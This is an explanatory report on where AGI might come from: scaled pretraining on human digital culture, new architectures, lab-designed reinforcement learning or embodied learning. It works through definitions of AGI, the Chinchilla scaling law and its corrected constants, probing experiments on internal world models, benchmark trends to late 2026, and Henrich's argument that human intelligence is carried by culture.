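# Whether artificial general intelligence will come from scaled training on human digital culture, from new architectures, or from practice and embodied learning

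## The question and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other companies are trying to build one. So far, their systems have gained most of their knowledge by learning to predict text, code, images and video that people made, which can together be called human digital culture. Many researchers expect that more training of this sort, with refinements, will lead to AGI. Others think AGI will require a different learning algorithm, practice on tasks that laboratories design, or experience of the physical world.

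Artificial general intelligence means a system that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can do, such as diagnosing an illness, spotting the flaw in a contract, learning a new trade and managing a year-long project. This report asks what will give such a system its abilities. The answer affects how soon it could arrive, because a company can plan when to buy more computers but not when it will make a scientific discovery. The answer also matters for safety, because a model that picked up its habits from human writing may need different precautions from one trained to maximize a score.

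### How developers make a current model

A neural network is a program made of many simple, connected units. Each connection has a number, its weight (or parameter), that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training sets these weights automatically, starting from random values. In each step, the network produces an output, a formula scores how wrong it is, and a procedure called gradient descent shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. Training repeats this step an enormous number of times.

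A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, developers feed it human-made text and score each prediction by the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that gave the right token a probability of 0.5 scores 0.69, and one that gave it 0.01 scores 4.6. Gradient descent adjusts the network to lower the average score.

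Almost all of these models are transformers, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. A transformer's representation of each token draws on the tokens before it, and the network learns which of them matter, so it can link a pronoun to a noun several sentences earlier. During training, a transformer processes all the tokens in a passage at once, which suits the chips in large data centres. Developers have scaled the design up steeply, from 1.5 billion weights in OpenAI's GPT-2 to 175 billion in its successor, GPT-3. They measure the computation in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six FLOPs per weight per token, so a model of GPT-3's size needs about 3 × 10²³ FLOPs to train on 300 billion tokens.

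Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Much of it is reinforcement learning (RL), which is training by trial and error in which actions that earn a reward become more likely. At first the reward came mainly from people who rated the model's answers. Increasingly it comes from programs that check whether the model's solution to a coding problem or its proof is correct. Researchers call this RL with verifiable rewards. The news site Transformer, in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, credits it with much of the recent progress in reasoning, coding and computer use, but adds that most of what models know still comes from pretraining. After post-training, developers freeze the weights, so they stay the same however long the model works. The model can still use whatever is in its prompt, which researchers call in-context learning.

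### Four places the ability could come from

On the data-led view, general ability comes chiefly from training ever larger models on human digital culture. People have recorded so much of what they know and how they reason that a model that predicts the record well enough has to acquire much of the skill behind it. If this is right, larger models with more human data should keep improving at all kinds of tasks, including ones nobody trained them for, and their prediction error should keep falling along the fitted curves called scaling laws. A plateau would count against the view, as would a lasting failure at something the record covers thoroughly, or a system that reached the same breadth with hardly any human data.

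AI progress has not plateaued yet. In March 2025 the writer Benjamin Todd argued that four drivers of progress would keep working through 2028: pretraining, reinforcement learning, extra computation when answering, and agent scaffolding, meaning software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that all four have kept working so far. This gives the data-led view only limited support, since pretraining is just one of the four.

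The lab-led view emphasises what a developer builds for the model to practise on, such as tasks, rewards and simulations. It predicts that models will be strongest where a laboratory has built plenty of exercises with checkable answers, and will lag in neighbouring fields where it has not. Broad gains in fields for which nobody built exercises would be evidence against it. The most ambitious form of this view drops human data altogether. David Silver, who led DeepMind's reinforcement learning research from 2013 to 2026, has raised over $1 billion for Ineffable Intelligence, a company that pursues general ability through experience and play alone. His precedent is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that beat specialised game-playing programs without studying any examples of human play. But a game ends with a clear winner, while in most work it is hard to tell which action deserved a reward, and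 Transformer reports that current models still struggle in such situations.

Supporters of the architecture-led view think that neither more data nor more practice will be enough, because the network design or the learning algorithm is wrong. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best known of them. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes holds a sharper version, based mainly on the human brain. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he points out that one brain design, simple enough to fit in the genome, went on to invent farming, science and rocket ships, none of which has much to do with life on the savannah. He concludes that a far better learning algorithm than today's must exist, and guesses that it could reach human level on something like one consumer gaming chip, with a thousandth of the training computation that LLMs used in 2022. He therefore predicts that LLMs will stop short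 of AGI however much their developers add to them, and that something else will then pass them using far less computation. Byrnes accepts that he would be wrong if LLMs reached AGI first, and expects to find out "quite soon".

Embodied learning means learning by sensing and acting, in the physical world or in a simulation of it. Those who think it necessary expect models trained on text to stay unreliable on tasks that depend on cause and effect. They expect systems that have acted in the world to do better even at desk work, such as planning how to enter a new market. If a system without embodied learning could reliably carry out long plans, that would be strong evidence against their view.

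People do learn quickly from hands-on experience. The author of Transformer's article needed 50 supervised hours at the wheel to qualify for a Florida driving licence. Waymo's driving system, though, has covered more than 200 million real miles and billions of simulated ones, which is hundreds of human lifetimes. It has had all the driving experience anyone could ask for and still learns far more slowly than a teenager. The comparison therefore supports a better learning algorithm at least as much as it supports giving AI a body. (A defender of embodied learning could answer that the teenager brings some sixteen years of moving about in the world.)

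Hardly anyone pursues only one of these pathways. Current models are transformers, an architectural invention, pretrained on human data and then trained by reinforcement learning on tasks that a laboratory built. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its September 2026 flagship, presents the model as the product of years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together. The architecture is changing too. The newsletter Latent Space describes Astra as "lightly looped", which usually means that the network passes its data through some of the same layers more than once. Researchers outside the mainstream also combine pathways. Some build world models, which predict how a situation will change, often given an action. These models need far more data than their developers have, so startups collect a new kind of human data by paying people to film themselves cooking and doing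 laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads.

The dispute is therefore about which ingredient limits further progress. If a laboratory could increase only one ingredient tenfold, a believer in the data-led pathway would ask for more human data and the computation to learn from it. Byrnes would expect very little from a tenfold increase in anything while the algorithm stayed the same. According to Transformer, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis thinks existing techniques might scale to AGI with some innovation, but he puts the chance that "one or two big ideas" are still missing at roughly 50%.

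Credit may also be hard to assign. If LLM agents discover a new learning algorithm that leads to AGI, human data and the algorithm will each have produced AGI in a different sense. Byrnes considers this case but doubts it will happen, and he is more concerned with what follows the discovery than with who makes it.

### What would count as general

Part of the disagreement comes from the word AGI. After the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he thought AGI was here, and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said it had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, thought the announcement premature.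 OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Legg thinks Astra falls short of that standard too, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026).

Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'* that Hassabis defines AGI as having the full range of human cognitive abilities and doesn't consider strong scores on narrow tests enough. In remarks reproduced in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed for AGI*, he asked for consistent performance across all cognitive tasks. He also wanted a system that can invent scientific hypotheses as well as prove existing ones, and he has proposed testing this on a system that knows only what people knew in 1911. If that is the target, the record of human thought may not be enough, because the system has to go beyond it.

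Legg's scale starts lower, with "minimal AGI", which The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes as an agent that can do the everyday mental work most people manage. Full AGI extends to everything human minds have achieved, including exceptional feats such as new scientific theories. Minimal AGI is probably the target best suited to the data-led pathway, since people have left so many examples of ordinary intellectual work. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks the bar is too low. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, he called an earlier, similar wording of Legg's a subtle redefinition that moves the goal posts.

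Byrnes sets a harder standard than an exam. He says an AGI could, for example, write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue, all without human help. He argues that current AIs can do parts of such a project but need people to repeatedly step in, assign tasks and keep it on track. Very few individuals have built such a company either, but Byrnes allows for groups of AGIs as well as groups of people. Such a project takes years of self-direction and learning from whatever happens along the way. Models with frozen weights are weakest at this, which is one reason people who hold this standard tend to look for a new algorithm.

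*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the breadth of its mental abilities and its skill at each. To measure this, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists developed from a century of test results. The score covers ten abilities, each worth 10%: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to keep learning new information. Physical skills do not count towards the score, so under this definition a robot body could only be a means to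 AGI.

GPT-5's total of 57% hides a score of zero on one of the ten abilities. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that in people an extreme deficit in one ability usually impairs the whole, and it varies how the ten scores combine. It raises each score to a power p, averages the results and takes the p-th root. With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, which gives GPT-5 its 57%. With p = ½ the same scores give about 49%, and as p approaches zero the total does too, because one of the scores is zero. The lower p is, the more GPT-5's result depends on a memory that more human text would not obviously supply. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that Hendrycks and colleagues do not state whether it is enough for a system to perform well when someone prompts it. If it is, a system could score 100% without ever starting a project of its own, such as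 the company Byrnes describes.

### LeCun's objection to the word "general"

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that attempts to define artificial general intelligence rest on a mistake, because human intelligence is not general. In their view, evolution fitted people for survival in the physical world, and people think their intelligence is general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots. For example, the paper argues that humans are bad at chess. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest player of all time, is good only by human standards and is no match for programs that are not especially hard to write.

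Hassabis and Elon Musk replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, and so can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no single learning method is best for every problem. Both points seem right, but they have little bearing on the AGI that most people argue about. The theorem covers every possible problem, and most possible problems have no pattern to learn. Hassabis, Legg and Hendrycks and colleagues all limit their definitions to what humans can do. The paper's remaining objection to those definitions is that "general" is a misleading word for human breadth. That may well be true, but one can still ask what would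 give a machine the same breadth.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose a replacement, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, which could learn to exceed humans at anything important that people do and could fill in skills that people lack. It is measured by how quickly a system learns a new task. This changes the scoring in favour of the architecture-led pathway, because the thousands of tasks a model already knows from its training data don't count. They also recommend world models and self-supervised learning, both of which LeCun has worked on for years. In self-supervised learning, a system learns by predicting parts of its data from other parts, though LLM pretraining is also a form of this.

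### Where models stand in December 2026

The leading models do extremely well on many hard tests and surprisingly badly at some ordinary work. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions, the best score earlier in 2026 was 0.5%, according to R&D World. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software around the model and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Among other models released that month, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 72% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 35% on ARC Prize's scoreboard. ARC Prize cautions that even a near-perfect score does not prove AGI, because the games are bounded and deterministic. Tax work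 is less tidy and less well covered by exercises whose answers can be checked. On *DAYJOB*, a benchmark from Surge AI, which sells training data, agents must search through client records and catch problems the client has overlooked. The best model passed 10.8% of its attempts, and Astra passed 4.8%.

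## How predicting human data produces general ability

On the data-led view, a program trained only to predict the next token can learn arithmetic, geography and a fair amount about what people want. Following one prediction through pretraining is the easiest way to see how.

### One guess, step by step

Suppose the training text includes the sentence "She put the tray of water in the freezer, and by morning it had frozen." The network reads the tokens up to "had" and computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. A half-trained model might assign 0.40 to "frozen", 0.30 to "melted", 0.10 to "vanished" and 0.20 to all other tokens combined. The true token is "frozen", so the loss is −ln 0.40, or about 0.92.

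The next step is to correct the scores. Each score has a slope, which is how fast the loss would rise if that score went up. The slope equals the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is the true one. That gives −0.60 for "frozen", 0.30 for "melted", 0.10 for "vanished" and 0.20 for the rest, counted as a single token. Subtracting half of each slope from its score raises the probability of "frozen" to 0.50, lowers that of "melted" to 0.24 and reduces the loss to 0.69.

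Real training adjusts the weights rather than changing the scores directly, and it does so by much smaller amounts. A procedure called backpropagation works backwards through the network to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. Training then averages the corrections from a large batch of text before applying them.

The model uses the same weights for every sentence, so a change that makes "frozen" more likely here will also affect its predictions about ice rinks and Arctic harbours. A change that captures something about freezers will lower the loss on many other sentences. Later corrections will probably overwrite a change that only memorises this sentence, because it doesn't help anywhere else.

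### What good guesses require

The surest way to predict text is often to model the process that produced it. Suppose a model must predict the name that follows "The murderer was" at the end of a detective story. If it has learned only grammar, it can do no better than spread its probability over every name in the book. To put most of the probability on the right name, it has to keep track of who was where, who lied and what the author was hiding. Similarly, the last line of a proof follows from the lines before it, so a model that cannot follow the reasoning will guess badly whenever the proof is unfamiliar.

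*The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern, 2020) describes how a model's error, measured in bits per character, falls during training. Random guessing gives an error of 8 bits. Learning which letters are common lowers it to about 5, and learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4. Once the model has learned that "Washington" tends to appear near "Jefferson", the error drops below 3, and at around 2 its sentences start to make sense. After that, more advanced skills produce smaller reductions. Always choosing the right pronoun for a character called Janelle lowers the error by less than 0.02 bits per character, and remembering ten sentences later that someone is dead lowers it by less than 0.0001. Gwern puts human performance at about 0.7 bits, and argues that the gap between a fluent model and a person consists largely of reasoning, cause and effect, and insight into other minds.

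A model can often predict text with a shortcut, such as guessing the least suspicious character in the detective story. Gwern accepts that networks learn such shortcuts first, but expects them to stop being good enough as the data grows. For example, a lookup table of sums is easier to learn than addition, and a small model may learn only the table. But no table can hold every sum on the internet, so beyond some point the simplest way to predict them all is to add. This is a good reason to expect some real learning, but it doesn't show that a particular model, trained on a particular amount of text, has got past its shortcuts.

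### Prediction as compression

Predicting text and compressing it are the same problem. If a model gives a token probability p, a method called arithmetic coding can store that token in −log₂ p bits. The sender and the receiver must run identical copies of the model. The sender starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities. The sender keeps the piece belonging to the actual token, divides that piece in the same way for the next token, and so on. If three tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/16, the final piece is 1/128 wide. Identifying it takes 7 bits, plus an overhead of at most 2 bits for the whole message. The receiver repeats the divisions to recover the tokens.

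Conversely, a code that uses b bits for a token implies a probability of 2⁻ᵇ for that token. Lowering the loss is therefore equivalent to shortening the compressed text. The two differ only in units, since natural logarithms give the loss in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. In the freezer example, the correction shortened the code for "frozen" from 1.32 bits to 0.99.

Compression also shows why memorising cannot get a model very far. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion weights. At two bytes each, the weights occupy 140 gigabytes. The training text was 1.4 trillion tokens, or about 5.6 terabytes if a token averages four characters. That is 40 times the size of the weights, so the model could not store it all. Chinchilla also trained on most of this text only about once, although it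 went through Wikipedia more than three times, so its training loss mostly reflects predictions about passages that were new to it.

The ability to compress data does not prove that a program is intelligent. A ZIP program, for example, shrinks a file by finding repeated strings, without processing their meaning.

### The scaling law

Developers want to know how far the loss will fall before they pay for a large training run. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion weights, on 5 to 500 billion tokens of text. They then fitted this formula to the results:

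L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- L is the average loss per token at the end of pretraining.
- N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited text, because human writing is partly unpredictable. (Nobody can be sure what a stranger will call their cat.)
- A/N^α is the penalty for having a model of limited size. A sets how large the penalty is and α sets how quickly it shrinks as the model grows.
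- B/D^β is the matching penalty for limited training text.

The published constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI tried to reproduce them in *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024). They did not have the original data, so they recovered 240 data points from the colours of the dots in one of the original paper's charts. The published formula fitted these points badly, partly because β had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28. The fitting program had also stopped too early, as the original team confirmed. The corrected constants are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658.

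The table applies both sets of constants to two DeepMind models. Gopher had 280 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla used about as much computation, but had a quarter as many weights and trained on more than four times as many tokens. The table's figures are in nats per token, with totals rounded after adding.

| | Gopher, published | Chinchilla, published | Gopher, corrected | Chinchilla, corrected |
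|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unavoidable loss (E) | 1.690 | 1.690 | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Penalty for model size | 0.052 | 0.083 | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Penalty for limited text | 0.251 | 0.163 | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Total loss | 1.993 | 1.937 | 2.000 | 1.974 |

Both fits predict a lower loss for Chinchilla than for Gopher, which was far too big for the amount of text it learned from. They differ on how much further scaling can reduce the loss. Chinchilla is 0.247 above the unavoidable loss with the published constants but only 0.157 above it with the corrected ones, which leaves over a third less to gain. The returns also diminish steeply. Under the corrected fit, halving Chinchilla's penalties for limited model size and limited text would lower the loss from 1.97 to 1.90, but would require a model 7.3 times larger, 6.7 times as much text and about 49 times the computation.

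The formula also gives the best way to divide a fixed computing budget between model size and text. Computation grows with N × D, so a larger model must be trained on less text. The split is best when a 1% increase in size would help exactly as much as a 1% increase in text, which happens when αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. With the corrected constants, both are about 0.028 for Chinchilla. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) explains that the best ratio of tokens to weights hardly changes with the budget because α and β are nearly equal. That ratio is about 20, whereas the constants from the faulty fit give about 70, which was one clue to the error.

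Before Chinchilla, developers followed a 2020 analysis in which Kaplan and colleagues recommended that developers with ten times the compute train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Many developers now deliberately train on well over 20 tokens per weight. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio only minimises training loss for a given training budget. A smaller model trained for longer is cheaper to run.

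### What the formula leaves out

The scaling law predicts a model's average loss per token, which isn't a measure of intelligence. Every token counts equally towards the loss, whether it is a comma or the name of the murderer in a detective novel. Suppose a model reads such a novel of 100,000 tokens and, through better reasoning, raises the probability of the murderer's name from 10% to 90%. Its average loss on the book falls by 0.00002. The gap in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla is over a thousand times larger, and the formula doesn't show what Chinchilla had learned to predict better.

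Small differences in loss can go with large differences in ability. A loss of 1.993 corresponds to a typical probability of 13.6% on the right token, and a loss of 1.937 to 14.4%. But Hoffmann and colleagues found that Chinchilla beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. It scored 67.5% on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, more than seven points above Gopher. They had to run the tests to learn this, because the formula predicts only loss.

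The formula is also less reliable outside the range of models used to fit it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to the smaller runs in the original data and used it to predict the larger ones. The predictions got worse as the gap in computation between the smaller and larger runs grew.

### The scaling hypothesis

The scaling hypothesis goes much further than the scaling law. It holds that general intelligence will come from simple networks and simple learning algorithms once they have enough data and computation. In May 2022 Nando de Freitas, then a researcher at DeepMind, wrote, "It's all about scale now! The Game is Over!" Gary Marcus recalled the remark in Fortune (2025), where he argued that the industry had put about half a trillion dollars into an idea unlikely to succeed.

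The hypothesis is right only if loss keeps falling as developers scale up training and lower loss brings deeper abilities. Those abilities must also amount to general intelligence at a scale somebody can afford, without a new kind of network.

The best-supported claim is that loss keeps falling as training scales up. Gwern notes that GPT-3's loss roughly matched what was extrapolated from much smaller models. The main objection is that scaling faces practical limits. By 2024, critics were warning that companies had used up the readily available text, and that scaling might have a couple of orders of magnitude left or might already be over.

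The best evidence on whether lower loss brings deeper abilities is again GPT-3. It could pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt, although nobody had designed it to. Critics replied that this ability came as a surprise, and that no law predicts such surprises. Loss falls along a smooth curve, but the curve doesn't show which ability will appear next, or whether any will. Gwern largely concedes this, and knows of nobody who made numerical predictions of GPT-3's abilities in advance.

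The claim that general intelligence is within reach has weaker support. *larger language models may disappoint you* grants that loss will keep falling and that a perfect predictor would be intelligent, but questions why the next affordable increase in scale should matter much. Most of what people mean by AGI might depend on the last small reduction in loss before the unavoidable minimum, a difference too small for researchers to distinguish from measurement noise. Supporters of scaling reasonably answer that going from GPT-2 to GPT-3 clearly helped, but this extrapolates from very few steps. Gwern had similar doubts before GPT-3, thinking that the subtler patterns might need more text than exists, or that a model might keep absorbing facts forever without learning to reason.

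Matching human prediction accuracy also doesn't show that a model has general intelligence. Chinchilla's loss of about 1.95 nats per token is 2.8 bits, or 0.7 bits per character at four characters per token. Gwern gives the same level for people, yet no one considered Chinchilla a general intelligence. The comparison is rough, because the texts differ and the human figures come from asking people to guess the next character, which they rarely practise. Still, a model can apparently match people's average by predicting names, dates and boilerplate much better than they do while remaining worse at reasoning.

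Finally, the hypothesis assumes that no new design is needed. Gwern compares large networks with human brains, which look much like scaled-up primate brains, and suspects that even older network designs would have worked with enough computation. By Gwern's account, DeepMind held a weaker view in 2020, that scale matters but researchers must still find the right algorithms piece by piece. Some prominent researchers have since moved towards that position. Transformer reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early champion of scale, calls 2020 to 2025 the age of scaling and thinks the field is now back in an age of research. In a survey of 475 AI researchers, described in TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy*, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They were judging the systems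 of early 2025, which were far weaker than today's.

### Whether models build an internal picture of the world

If prediction forces a model to learn what underlies the text, researchers should be able to find that knowledge inside the model. Two experiments described in Transformer have looked for it in small worlds where the right answer is known.

In 2022 researchers trained a small GPT-style model on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The lists contained only sequences of squares, without the board or the rules. The researchers then trained a much smaller network, called a probe, that could work out the position of the discs from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to match a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the new board. This showed that the model was using its internal board to choose moves, which the probe alone could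 not show because a probe can sometimes find information that a network stores but never uses.

In the other experiment, researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn driving directions in New York City. The models became almost flawless at predicting the next turn. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the predictions, it was full of nonsensical routes and physically impossible streets. The models got lost on detours because they had no accurate map for finding another route.

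The two results are compatible. An Othello board has only 64 squares, and the same few rules apply everywhere on it, so learning the rules is probably the most efficient way to predict the moves. Manhattan's grid is fairly regular, but much of New York's map consists of separate facts. A model can get nearly every turn right on ordinary trips by learning local patterns, and the remaining prediction error does little to push it toward combining them into a consistent map.

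A very good predictor can have a coherent model of its world or a broken one, and its score on ordinary examples won't show which. A supporter of scaling could reply that an almost flawless predictor still makes some errors, and that Gwern expects understanding to come from removing those last errors. That reply is consistent, but it weakens the practical case for scaling, since developers only ever get almost flawless models. The safer conclusion is that prediction can produce an internal world model, and that researchers have to test for one with unfamiliar cases, such as closed roads.

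### The trend to late 2026

Loss alone is not enough to determine how capable models have become, so researchers also track results on tests. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. It estimates test difficulty and model ability together, which lets Epoch compare models that never took the same tests. The scale is relative, and no score on it represents AGI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

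| Model | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 143 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 174 |

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report the last figure in *The Epoch Brief* and note that it is a record and above the earlier trend. Scores can shift by a couple of points as Epoch adds results, so small gaps mean little. GPT-4 led for about a year, but according to Epoch AI no later model has led for much more than three months.

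Progress has sped up. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which are trained by reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this training improved by only 6 points a year. The last to set a record among them was GPT-4.5, which scored 138 in February 2025, when o1 had already reached 143. Another Epoch AI analysis finds that progress rose from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to 15 afterwards, and also links the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Pretraining supplied the base for all of these models and was still producing gains, but it doesn't explain why progress roughly doubled in speed.

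A single score also hides much unevenness. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, shows that Astra led the overall index in September 2026 with 166, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics but scored 164 on software engineering, three points behind Fable 5.1. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

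The critics of 2024 have a mixed record. When company bosses played down their AGI forecasts, the critics took it as a sign that further gains would be limited, but the leading score has since risen by more than 40 points. They were also inclined to think that language models learn only the kinds of task in their training data, partly because the models did badly on unfamiliar puzzles. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 and the new mathematical proofs of 2026 are now strong evidence against that view.

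Their predictions about methods were more accurate. They expected that models could improve by practising against themselves in fields such as programming, where a computer can check the result, and that most other fields would be harder. Models have improved a great deal at coding and mathematics through practice, but they still fail most attempts at the tax work in Surge AI's test. Nobody has tested their central claim, that scaling alone had virtually no chance of producing AGI, because every leading developer added reinforcement learning as it scaled.

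## Whether human intelligence is itself carried by culture

Human writing might be nothing more than a convenient thing to train on, since there is so much of it. Some supporters of the data-led view make a stronger claim. They think that most of human intelligence is knowledge that earlier people worked out and passed on, so a model trained on the record gets its intelligence from much the same place as a child does. The argument has five steps:

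1. Human brains differ only modestly from those of other apes.
2. What people can do has grown enormously while their brains stayed the same.
3. The growth came from knowledge that people accumulated and taught to each other.
4. Much of that knowledge is now digital.
5. A learner that absorbs it will gain much of human intelligence.

The first three steps draw heavily on *The Secret of Our Success*, a 2015 book by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. *Limits to Learning*, an essay that applies Henrich's ideas to AI, takes them to an extreme, putting the difference in individual intelligence between people and chimpanzees at "small to none".

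### How different human brains are

Human brains are about three times the size of other great apes' brains, which may be more than a modest difference. *Limits to Learning* suggests that larger brains, like larger neural networks, learn more from the same data. But size alone doesn't show whether people are better at thinking in general or only at something more specific.

In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. If people simply have more general intelligence, the children should have done better at everything. If people have evolved a special talent for learning from others, the children should have done better than the apes on social tasks and about as well on physical ones, such as tracking a hidden reward or comparing quantities.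 The table gives the share of correct responses.

| | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a solution after watching someone demonstrate it | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a hidden reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |

The averages fit the second prediction very well, and the gap in copying is huge, but some of the details fit less well. The children beat the chimpanzees on three of the four tasks about cause and effect, and lost only on the one that involved handling a tool. Herrmann and colleagues accept that the distinctive human ability might be understanding hidden causes of every kind, including other people's thoughts, which would be an improvement in general reasoning. The chimpanzees were also ten years old on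 average, so the toddlers had matched animals four times their age. And the children had been talking for about a year, so they had already absorbed some culture.

Even on the most favourable reading, the experiment leaves an important role for the brain. It shows that people are born with an unusual gift for learning from others, and without that gift the accumulated knowledge would be useless to them. A language model doesn't need this inborn gift, because pretraining forces the model to imitate. *Limits to Learning* even suggests that a cat's brain could probably match GPT-4 as a language model if someone could set its connections directly, though nobody can test that.

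### What people gained without new brains

Arithmetic illustrates the second step. Roman numerals dominated the West for over a thousand years, although they are clumsy for calculation and have no zero. Scholars such as Fibonacci brought in Hindu-Arabic numerals in the 12th and 13th centuries. Seven-year-olds now use these numerals, which generations of Romans never thought of. Literacy has also gone from rare to common far too quickly for genes to explain.

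The claim that human abilities grew through culture while brains stayed much the same is weaker over longer periods. Henrich argues that genes and culture evolved together. Cooking allowed jaws and guts to shrink, and the growing stock of things to learn favoured bigger brains and longer childhoods, so brains changed during much of the time that culture was building up. The claim holds best for roughly the last ten thousand years, a period that includes farming, writing and science. This period shows how much a learner can gain from better material without changing itself, but it shows this only for human learners.

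### How knowledge accumulates and disappears

Henrich's most persuasive evidence comes from people who lacked the local culture. European explorers with normal brains starved in parts of the Arctic where the Inuit lived, because they didn't know how to build igloos, hunt the local animals or make suitable clothes.

Henrich also describes how people in the Amazon make bitter manioc safe to eat by scraping, grating, washing and cooking it over several days. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste but leaves enough cyanide to cause illness years later. Anyone who skipped the other steps to save time would probably notice nothing wrong for a long while. The full procedure keeps people safe even though none of them fully understand why it works.

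The evidence from children who grew up without human contact is weak, though they would seem to be an even better test. *On the Shoulders of Giants*, an online essay making a similar argument about AI, says they end up about as intelligent as other great apes. When a reader asked for a well-documented case, the author pointed to Wikipedia and admitted to not having looked into the documentation. Such children have often suffered severe neglect as well.

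If culture carries skill, a small group should find it harder to keep what it knows. Henrich published a simple model of this in 2004. Each generation has N learners, who all try to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse than their teacher, typically by an amount α. Their results also vary, by an amount β, so a few lucky or inventive learners may do better. With the distribution Henrich chose, the best learner beats the teacher, on average, when

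β(ln N + 0.577) > α

The group needs about 616 learners to keep the skill from declining if α is seven times β, and about 4,550 if the skill is harder to copy and α is nine times β.

Henrich used the model to explain why toolkits became simpler in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia more than ten thousand years ago. Tasmanians later stopped making bone tools, and by the time Europeans arrived they had a much simpler toolkit than mainland Australians. But the islanders may have dropped some tools because they no longer needed them, rather than because they forgot how to make them.

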